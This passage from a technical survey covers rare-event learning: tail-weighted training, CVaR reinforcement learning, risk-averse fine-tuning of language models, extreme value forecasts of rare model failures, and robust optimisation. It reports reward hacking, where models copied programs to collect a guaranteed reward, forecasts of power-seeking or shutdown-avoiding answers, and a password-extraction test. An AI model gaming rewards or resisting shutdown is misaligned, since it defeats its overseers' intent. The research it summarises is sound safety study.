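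Other changes to training also seem to help. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that AI models generally detect less of the extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead than ECMWF's physics-based system. It attributes this largely to smoothing and finds that recent improvements in training can reduce it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that how much a model mutes extremes is more closely related to training choices, including the weighting of the loss, than to the type of network. However, the models it compares differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of loss weighting.

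Some weather models already give extreme values more weight in training. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, a model for the United States whose training gives these values up to three times the usual weight. Its developers capped the weight to keep the loss on the most intense examples from growing uncontrollably. They call the weighting a partial solution and did not test it on storms stronger than any in the training data.

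A loss function cannot restore information that was deleted from the training data. The FourCastNet networks were all trained the same way, so the difference between those trained with and without strong cyclones came from the data. Sun and colleagues state that weighted losses can help with storms that are rare in the training set but will not help with storms missing from it. This agrees with the two-worlds argument in the previous section, though that argument does not rule out an improvement by luck. Sun and colleagues also did not train any networks with a weighted loss.

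No published experiment appears to combine the removal of extreme weather from the training data with a tail-weighted loss. Researchers could do this by repeating the FourCastNet experiment with extra weight on low pressures in the tropics. With every state below 988 hPa removed, the largest weights would go to cyclones just above that limit. This might make the predicted storms stronger, because FourCastNet underestimates Category 5 cyclones even when it has trained on them. To test whether the weights did more than correct this general bias, the researchers would also have to train networks on the full data with the same loss. If the weights helped both sets of networks equally, the gap between them would remain and would still be due to the missing storms.

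## Learners that generate their own data

In the weather experiments, researchers decided which storms to leave out of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the training data comes from the learner's own attempts, so the events missing from it depend partly on what the learner tries. A simulated car that always stays behind slow tractors produces no examples of overtaking one badly, but it would produce some if it started overtaking.

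The learner follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The return of an attempt, such as one drive or one written answer, is the total of its rewards. The policy-gradient method runs a batch of attempts and makes the actions in the high-return attempts more likely. Because higher returns are better, CVaR here means the average return over the worst fraction α of attempts, and the goal of training is to raise it.

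### Learning only from the worst attempts

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the standard way to do this at the time. The learner makes N attempts and finds q, the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/(αN)) × Σ (return − q) × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt's actions,

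where the sum covers only the worst αN attempts. The factor (return − q) is never positive, so the step makes the actions in these attempts less likely, especially in those furthest below q. With N = 400 and α = 5%, 20 attempts determine the step, and the other 380 serve only to locate q.

The method wastes data and can also fail completely. In the Guarded Maze test, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. On the short path, a guard is present in 20% of attempts and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The guard's mean deduction over all attempts on that path is therefore 6.4 points, but over the worst 5% of attempts it is about 76. The short path has the best average return, while a longer path around the guard has the best CVaR.

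The standard method never learned the long path, although the learner took it in up to half of the attempts in some batches. Those attempts were never among the worst 5%, so they did not affect the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In most batches, all of the worst attempts reached neither the goal nor the guard and had the same return, −32. The factor (return − q) was therefore zero for all of them, and the policy did not change.

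They prove that larger batches do not help. If a fraction β of attempts share the lowest return, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For β = 25%, α = 5% and N = 400, this probability is less than one in ten million over a million steps. A larger N lowers it further, because a batch is then even less likely to contain too few of these failures to fill the worst 5%.

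### Recovering the discarded successes

Greenberg and colleagues combined soft risk with a new sampler. Soft risk starts training with α at 100% and lowers it gradually, so that successful attempts influence the policy early on. With soft risk alone, the learner took the short path because it was no longer averse enough to the guard's fees. The sampler identifies the conditions that produce the worst returns and creates them more often, here by raising the guard's frequency and fee. Importance weights correct for the change. With the sampler alone, the learner still overlooked successful attempts. With both, it found the long path.

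They also tested a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader acts 20 times, and each action has a 0.2% chance of being an emergency brake, so about 4% of attempts contain one. With α = 1%, the combined method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a longer distance from the leader than a policy trained on average return, and avoided that policy's rare accidents. The standard CVaR method, which is meant to improve CVaR, had a worse CVaR than the average-return policy.

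The sampler requires some control over the training conditions. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, avoid this requirement by keeping every attempt but counting any return above a cap C as C. The capped average is

E[min(return, C)] = C − E[(C − return)+].

For a fixed C, maximising the capped average is the same as maximising the reward version of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with C as the threshold. If C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, that policy also has the best capped average. Successful attempts now count as better than failures, but an extremely high return counts no more than a decent one.

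Mead and colleagues made the Guarded Maze harder by removing the limit on step costs and trained each method six times. Return capping found the long path every time. The standard method never reached the goal. A version built on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found the long path twice and the short path once, and did not reach the goal in the other three runs.

The right cap is unknown, so the method estimates it during training, starting from a minimum that the developers choose. The results in the mazes depended heavily on that minimum. When it was high, the learner settled on the short path before it had discovered the long one. On a simulated moon landing, the method worked consistently only when the minimum came from a policy already trained on average return, which requires extra computation.

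### Fine-tuning language models against their worst outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to write text that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft risk to RLHF. The method first uses all attempts in a batch, then gradually drops those with the highest returns until only the worst fraction α remains. It starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or harmless text, so that good attempts are common from the beginning.

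They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to write harmless continuations of two kinds of often toxic text. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts in the test data, where higher is better. Quark is an earlier method that trains a model to unlearn undesirable text.

| Training | Film reviews | Online comments (Jigsaw) | RealToxicityPrompts |
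|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning on positive or harmless text | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gains over ordinary RLHF are several times as large as the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because the scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three runs. The risk-averse model also became slightly worse at predicting real reviews. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In a single run with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the score on negative film prompts improved from −1.51 to −1.11.

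These scores measure average performance on difficult prompts, not the worst responses a model might give to a prompt. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured CVaR over responses. They retested the method with a 70-million-parameter model on a safety task, again with higher scores for safer text. Training with α = 10%, which concentrates on the tail, gave higher scores than training with α = 90% on both the worst 20% of responses (8.48 against 5.57) and the worst 80% (9.14 against 8.74). On film reviews, training with α = 10% gave better results on the worst 20% of responses (0.66 against 0.29) but worse results on the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89), although the scores varied widely between runs.

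Liu and colleagues' own method uses a learned threshold, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, instead of selecting the worst attempts, and it did better in most comparisons. It also takes α as an input, so users can adjust how cautious a single model is after training. But the smallest α in training was 10%, so the results give little evidence of how the method would handle a harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

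### Fine-tuning image and molecule generators

A flow model generates an image or a molecule by gradually transforming random noise. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, derived the distribution that such a model should have after fine-tuning on CVaR. Let κ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. The best new probability of an output x is proportional to

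old probability of x × exp(−(t − reward of x)+ / (ακ)).

Outputs with a reward above the threshold t keep their frequencies relative to one another, and outputs below it become rarer. With α = 20% and κ = 1, an image with a reward 0.5 below t becomes about 12 times rarer relative to images above t. Developers can find t from samples of the pre-trained model and then fine-tune once, whereas an earlier method, Flow Density Control, needs several rounds of fine-tuning.

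Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to raise a score that predicts human preferences. They gave each method 82 hours of GPU time.

| Training | Average score | Average over the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | −1.147 |
| Average reward | 0.852 | −0.370 |
| Flow Density Control | 0.633 | −0.604 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 0.850 | −0.306 |

Most of the improvement in the tail came from fine-tuning itself. CVaR added 0.064, about twice the stated margin of error of either score, and made the images slightly less varied.

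The same approach can favour the best outputs instead. In a search for stable molecules, training on the best 10% raised the average reward of that group to 183 ± 16, compared with 167 ± 7 after training on the average, so the two ranges overlap. The single best molecule scored 5,059 with the first method and 1,069 with the second.

The formula multiplies the pre-trained model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability before fine-tuning still has zero probability afterward, whatever its reward.

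### Weighting rare successes

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give more weight to rare successes. Let p(τ) be the probability that an attempt's reward exceeds τ, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their method, TailRL, replaces the first of these objectives with the second:

average reward = ∫ p(τ) dτ, TailRL objective = ∫ log p(τ) dτ.

Because of the logarithm, raising p(τ) from 0.001 to 0.002 is worth as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

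The learner makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the method divides the credit for each level of reward equally among the attempts that exceed it. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. Three of them share the credit for levels up to 0.2, so each gets 0.067. Only the last attempt exceeds the levels from 0.2 to 1, so it gets another 0.8. Its total credit is 13 times that of each attempt that earned 0.2, although its reward is only five times as large.

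Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that train for a high average reward. In the first of their four tasks, the model drew a box around an object in a photograph, and the reward was how much that box overlapped the correct one. TailRL with 16 attempts per image did better than either method with 1,024. The gap was widest for very small objects and those that nearly filled the frame, where average overlap was 0.49 with TailRL and about 0.30 with the others.

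The second task was to find the shortest path through a maze, with partial credit for getting closer to the goal. The starting policies succeeded on 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts, depending on how long they had trained on solved mazes. TailRL reliably improved the weakest policy, but GRPO and RLOO did not. The three methods performed similarly when they started from the best policy.

In the third task, a model had to click on the right element of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one click, but TailRL needed eight tries to match the success rate RLOO reached with 1,024. A larger model needed four. These results come from one training run per method.

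The fourth task was to make C++ programs faster. The reward was the speed-up if the program was correct and zero otherwise. Before training, 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the original program, which is always correct and gives a reward of exactly 1. With TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. TailRL also produced more incorrect programs.

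Those errors matter little if someone can test many programs and keep the fastest. The TailRL gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for the expected best result of one attempt, two attempts, and so on. A car has only one attempt at each situation on the road, so CVaR suits driving better.

### When no attempt contains the outcome

An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in about 6% of batches of 64 attempts, since 1 − 0.999⁶⁴ = 0.062. It gives no direct signal in the others, whether it is a success for TailRL or a failure for CVaR. For a reward level that an attempt exceeds with probability p, TailRL's average weight with N attempts is

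(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p,

which is the chance that the group contains such an attempt, divided by p. The full objective would give it a weight of 1/p.

| Probability per attempt | Groups of 64 that contain the outcome | Weight in the full objective | Average weight with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 100 | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 1,000 | 62 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 100,000 | 64 |

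The weight cannot exceed the number of attempts. This may explain why TailRL, starting from a success rate of 0.024% on the mazes, learned with 16 attempts per maze but not with four. Ramasubramanian and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a group contains a success. But even with four attempts per maze, 5,000 training steps of 256 mazes each would have produced about 1,200 successes at the initial rate. With a weight of at most four, these were probably too few to change the policy.

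More attempts make a rare outcome more likely to appear, as long as the policy keeps trying the actions that can produce it. The 1-in-1,000 outcome has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 50 batches of 64 attempts. But training also changes the outcome's probability. As policies trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy programs, they stopped producing the faster versions that had made up 2.1% of attempts. Exploration, which means continuing to try actions that do not currently look best, can keep such outcomes in the data. Policies trained with TailRL remained much more varied than those trained with GRPO or RLOO.

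Developers can also change where attempts begin. Suppose a driving simulator contains an overturned lorry in one of every 50,000 attempts. A batch of 400 then has a 0.8% chance of including one. If the developers start 5% of attempts just before an overturned lorry, each batch contains about 20 such attempts. Giving each of these an importance weight of 0.0004 would preserve the original objective and make its estimate far less noisy. A larger weight would make lorries count for more than they do in the original objective.

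Neither method can prepare a learner for overturned lorries if the simulator has none. The sampler in the driving game could make emergency braking more common because the game already included it, but it could not make the lead vehicle spill its load. Chaudhary and colleagues drew their prompts from a fixed collection, so their model never practised on kinds of prompt the collection lacked. A harm that does occur in the model's attempts can still be missing from the low-scoring tail if the reward model gives it a high score.

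Some researchers train policies using extreme value theory, which can estimate the probability of returns worse than any observed, but it gives the learner no information about what a lorry looks like. If the simulator contains no lorry, the two-worlds bound on the error stays at 50% no matter how many attempts the learner makes.

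## Extrapolating from the observed tail

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often a quantity will exceed the largest values on record. An engineer might use it to choose the height of a sea wall from 50 years of tide measurements. Such estimates are extrapolations, meaning predictions outside the range of the data. They depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail that cannot be tested with the data.

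### The generalised Pareto tail

The usual method sets a high threshold u and examines only the values above it. As *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* explains, this relies on a theorem from the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a value above u exceeds it by more than y is then

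(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ determines the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail with much larger extremes, and the average excess is infinite when ξ ≥ 1. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum value.

Suppose the developers of the driving model give every situation a risk score. One score in 1,000 exceeds 4, and one in 10,000 exceeds 5. If the tail is exponential, scores become ten times rarer with each additional point, so one in 10 million exceeds 8. For other values of the shape parameter ξ, each tenfold step in rarity raises the score by 10^ξ times as much as the previous step.

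| Shape ξ | Score that 1 in 100,000 exceeds | Score that 1 in 10 million exceeds | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 | 5.45 | 5.46 |
| −0.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 13.1 | none |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 49.8 | none |

All five tails fit the two observed frequencies. A sample of 10,000 has on average only one score above 5, so it gives little information about ξ. Even if the developers know that the tail is exponential, extrapolation magnifies small errors. If they estimate the 1-in-10,000 score as 5.3 instead of 5, their estimate of the 1-in-10-million score rises from 8 to 9.2. A lower threshold would give them more excesses to fit, but the theorem holds only for high thresholds.

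### Training on a fitted tail

With 10,000 attempts and α = 0.1%, CVaR is the average of just ten losses. A fitted tail uses all the losses above a lower threshold and calculates the CVaR from

CVaR = VaR + (σ + ξ · (VaR − u))/(1 − ξ).

In the example, the average of the worst 1 in 10 million scores is 8.4 with an exponential tail and 15.8 with ξ = 0.2.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* tests this on a financial problem. The seller of an option must pay the buyer the amount by which a share's price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price starts at 100 and jumps suddenly in about 2.5% of the simulated price paths. Each day a neural network decides how many shares the seller should hold to offset the possible payment. The researchers trained one network on the CVaR of the observed losses and an otherwise identical one on the CVaR of a fitted tail, both with α = 0.1%.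 They tested both on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, where the payment was among the largest 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Trained on the observed tail | Trained on the fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

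The fitted tail gave lower losses on extreme paths with 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 training paths, as well as with the full 400,000. This barely changes the overall average loss, because cutting the loss by 7.5 on one path in 1,000 lowers the average by less than 0.01. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail lowered the CVaR on new paths faster at first, but the two methods were level after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data. The advantage is therefore clear only on paths chosen for their extreme payments.

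Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn a high reward while keeping a cost, such as collisions, below a limit. Many methods limit only the average cost, so individual attempts can still exceed the limit often. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fit a generalised Pareto tail to the costs above the average. They add a high quantile of the fitted excess to the average as a safety margin, and require the total to stay within the limit. They also replay attempts with extreme costs or rewards more often during training.

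They tested the method on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles or obey a speed limit. The average cost settled below the cost limit of 25, and rewards were close to those of a method that limits only the average. A fixed margin also kept the cost within the limit but earned less reward. The learning curves show average costs, so they are weak evidence about how often single attempts exceeded the limit.

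One weakness of the fit is that it uses the average as its threshold, which is low given that the underlying theorem concerns high thresholds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from normal ones. They also enlarge the sample with costs from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the action. This correction is valid for an average, but it changes the sizes of the costs and so can distort the fitted tail.

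### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries before users send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that never occur in the test. They use each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response will show a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably get a harmless response in the test, but developers can still measure that probability by sampling many responses. For one specific response, they can calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities.

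Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail. The score then rises linearly with the logarithm of rarity. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻². The exponent halves from −4 to −2 as rarity increases tenfold, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase. One query in 10,000 would therefore have a probability above 10⁻¹, and one in 100,000 would have one above 10^(−0.5), or about 32%.

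The researchers tested the method on versions of the language model Claude, using queries that asked for hazardous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line.

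Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. A smaller test counted any response that contained a key word, and its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Across 100,000 sets of instructions to the model, forecasts of the highest probability of the undesirable answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

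The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, which is false if users adapt their attacks to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory. It estimates the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If one query in 100,000 exceeds that level, the chance that at least one of 50,000 queries does is 1 − 0.99999^50,000, or 39%.

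These methods can forecast a harmful response that never appeared in testing, because the model already gives it a small probability that the developers can measure. But the developers have to know which behaviour to look for.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability that a model produces a particular output when the distribution of its inputs is known exactly. Sampling would eventually give the answer, but an output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about once in a billion samples.

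Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The target outputs were single tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method to run the model only 65,536 times.

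One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target output more common and corrects for this with importance weights. The other extrapolates from the model's internal values. The better extrapolation method splits the values just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

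Importance sampling was the most accurate, and extrapolation also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. They also hope to train models to lower these estimates. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which uses failures that a search has already found. Lowering an extrapolated estimate might also prevent failures that no search has found.

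*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by defining a series of score levels and multiplying the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If a tenth of the inputs at each level reach the next one, six steps give a probability of one in a million.

These estimates all depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. An input with zero probability under that distribution adds nothing to the quantity being estimated, however badly the model responds to it.

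### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors of the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues. For the highest score among the inputs a model meets in use, they showed that

forecast − actual score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is noise that arises because the method treats the highest of M test scores as the score that one input in M + 1 exceeds, although by chance the true fraction may be quite different. This noise has the same distribution for every model, except for its scale, which depends on the scale of the model's tail. When the method fits a line through ten scores, the noise makes its forecasts too high on average.

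When the tail is not exponential, a curvature term appears, and a straight-line forecast is too low for heavier tails and too high for lighter ones. In the driving example, the straight line gives 8 for the 1-in-10-million score, but the true value is 13.1 if ξ = 0.2 (a heavier tail) and 6.3 if ξ = −0.2 (a lighter tail).

The occupancy term comes from a rare, risky kind of input that occurs in deployment but is missing from the test set by chance. This term always lowers the forecast.

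The forecasts were also inaccurate on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They tested eleven language models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no trend as models got larger.

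These errors are measured at each model's worst deployment size, so they look larger than they would at a size chosen in advance. Forecasts for other scores tended to err in the opposite direction. With 5,000 test prompts, forecasts of response length and of an automatic toxicity rating were too high on average, as straight-line forecasts are when the tail is bounded.

### Training a model to be predictable

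Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on rare inputs are largely unrelated to its scores on common ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores from common inputs alone. They therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. Each training step randomly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, compares the line with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared error.

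A model can also become more predictable by becoming riskier. In an early version of the method, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The final method therefore follows a score's gradient only when doing so would lower the score.

The researchers tested forecastability training on two tasks. In the password game, they instructed a 600-million-parameter language model never to reveal a secret password, and every prompt was an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were particularly effective because the researchers had optimised them against the original model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

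In the other task, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually had no such layouts, and a deployment set of 1,920 had about three. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords and layouts. Calibration means using past errors to correct a forecast after it is made.

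| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Training for low risk or high return | below 6 | 15 |
| The same with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| The same with calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, forecastability training reduced the typical forecast error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. But it also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and developers hardly need an accurate forecast of so small a risk. Training directly for low risk lowered that probability about as much. On the grid, forecastability training raised the average return by 27%, compared with 18% for training directly on the return.

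A gentler version keeps the scores close to their original values and is more informative about forecasting itself. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. An earlier attempt on toxic prompts with the stronger method ruined the models' ordinary replies, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count its results as evidence.

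### Larger values and different kinds of event

In the driving example, suppose that an overturned lorry, which appears in one situation in 50,000, has a risk score of 12. None of the 10,000 recorded situations includes one, so the recorded scores and any tail fitted to them would be the same if overturned lorries scored 2. The exponential tail implies that one situation in 100 billion scores 12 or more, so it underestimates the frequency of such scores by a factor of at least 2 million.

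Developers can extrapolate to larger values of a quantity they have measured. For example, they could use the scores from recorded animal encounters to estimate how bad the worst of a million such encounters would be, but those scores contain no information about overturned lorries. The hedging networks did not face this problem, because the simulator produced price jumps in both training and testing.

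Schwarzer and Niekum also needed examples of the rare kind. Their 33 training passwords came with 99 of the optimised prompts, and the training sets for the grid contained about 60 layouts with many traps. The final tests used new passwords and layouts of the same kinds.

In another experiment, the test sets contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment sets only the other kinds. The original model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, and training reduced it by a factor of about 59, nearly the same as before. But the researchers had split the training data in the same way, so the model had trained on every kind of prompt in the deployment sets and, as they note, the experiment does not test an unforeseen shift. If the training sets for the grid had contained no layouts with traps, no split of the data would have shown the forecast's error on them, and there would have been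 no such error for training to reduce.

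## Supplying the missing events

Neither weights nor a fitted tail can cover events missing from the data, so developers have to add knowledge from outside the sample, which they can do in several ways.

| Method | Outside knowledge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Altering recorded examples (Wasserstein DRO) | A distance between cases, and the belief that small changes leave the right response the same | The event is too far from every recording |
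| Reserving weight for unrecorded cases (total-variation DRO) | A list of possible cases and the loss on each | Absurd cases dominate |
| Simulation | Physical laws, or recordings from elsewhere | Unrealistic scenes |
| Generated samples | The generator's assumptions and any other data it learned from | New mixtures of old kinds |
| Targeted collection | Real cases and their right responses | Unrepresentative selection |
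| Human-written scenarios | Experience and imagination | Hazards nobody thought of |

### Altering the recorded examples

The forms of DRO described so far only reweight the sample. Wasserstein DRO also lets the adversary change the examples, within a limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, compares two distributions to two piles of sand. Moving a grain from one point to another carries a set penalty, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest average penalty for reshaping one pile into the other. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution whose distance from the sample is at most a limit ρ.

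Searching through all these distributions would be hopeless, but the worst average loss in the ball has a dual form that treats each example separately:

worst average loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average over examples of max over z [ loss(z) − γ · cost of moving the example to z ] }.

The adversary moves each example to a nearby case z with a higher loss, and the objective subtracts a penalty of γ times a measure of how far the example moved. Suppose that this measure is the squared distance, and that thicker fog raises the loss on a fog scene by 2 per unit of distance. At γ = 10, the adversary's best move has length 0.1, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.7 with a penalty of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. A move of length 0.2 would raise the loss to 0.9, but its penalty of 0.4 would cancel the increase.

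Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned this into a training method with a fixed γ. Each step draws an example, alters it by gradient ascent on the bracketed term, and updates the model on the altered version. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. Their guarantees require a smooth loss and a large γ, so they cover only small to moderate changes.

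Ordinary adversarial training is closely related. It lets every example move up to the same distance ε and trains on the version with the highest loss. This corresponds to a Wasserstein ball that limits how far any probability can move, but not how much of it moves.

Both methods protect a neighbourhood of the data. Suppose an overturned lorry is at distance 5 from the nearest recording and the model's loss on it is 10. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 cannot reach it. A Wasserstein ball with a budget of 0.01 contains distributions with lorries, because moving one of the 10,000 examples that far takes up only 5²/10,000, or 0.0025, of the 0.01. But the adversary can raise the loss more by making the small change to the fog scene, which adds 20 to the loss per unit of budget, compared with about 0.4 for turning an ordinary road into a lorry scene.

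*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes the same preference when each case is either a failure or a success. The adversary first moves the examples closest to failure. If four scenes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units from failure and the adversary can move them 8 units in total, it moves the first three and half the weight of the fourth. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) likewise finds that the worst distribution, where one exists, places its points near the recorded ones.

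Whether two images count as near depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an image has 500,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. Darkening them all by 0.1 gives a squared distance of 5,000 from the original. Adding a small, distant lorry that changes 2,000 values by 0.5 gives a squared distance of only 500. The image with the lorry is therefore nearer to the original than the slightly darker image is, but a search within that smaller distance is more likely to find a pattern of noise that confuses the network than a lorry.

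A new event also needs the correct response as its label. Sinha and colleagues usually alter only the input, and they prevent label changes by giving them an infinite penalty. This is sensible when the adversary makes fog slightly thicker, because the correct response stays the same. But if the adversary added an overturned lorry to an empty road, the label would still be "keep going", and the car would be trained to drive into the lorry.

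### Reserving weight for unrecorded cases

Total-variation DRO removes the preference for nearby cases. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, and every move costs the same. An adversary with a budget r can therefore take a share r of the weight from the easiest examples and put it on the worst case of all. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) gives the result, which in the notation used here is

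worst average loss = r × largest possible loss + (1 − r) × CVaR over the worst fraction 1 − r.

A natural choice for r is the missing mass, estimated at 0.4% in an earlier example. With this value, the second term is 0.058 for the driving data. If the adversary can use only recorded cases, the largest loss is 4.0 and the worst average is 0.074. If it can also use lorries with a loss of 10, the worst average rises to 0.098.

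To calculate the second figure, developers need a lorry scene and its correct response, which is the information they lacked. They must also decide which other scenes are possible. If they include an absurd scene with a loss of 100, the worst average rises to 0.458 and training concentrates on that scene. If they include every conceivable image, the worst average may be infinite, because the logarithmic loss has no maximum. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, most of the literature restricts the adversary to cases that have positive probability under the reference distribution. When the reference distribution is the sample, this restriction excludes the missing events again.

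### Simulating extreme weather

A simulator can produce events very different from any on record if it models the processes that cause them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) turned ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which made an unusual westward turn in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves physical equations and corrects the results with a neural network.

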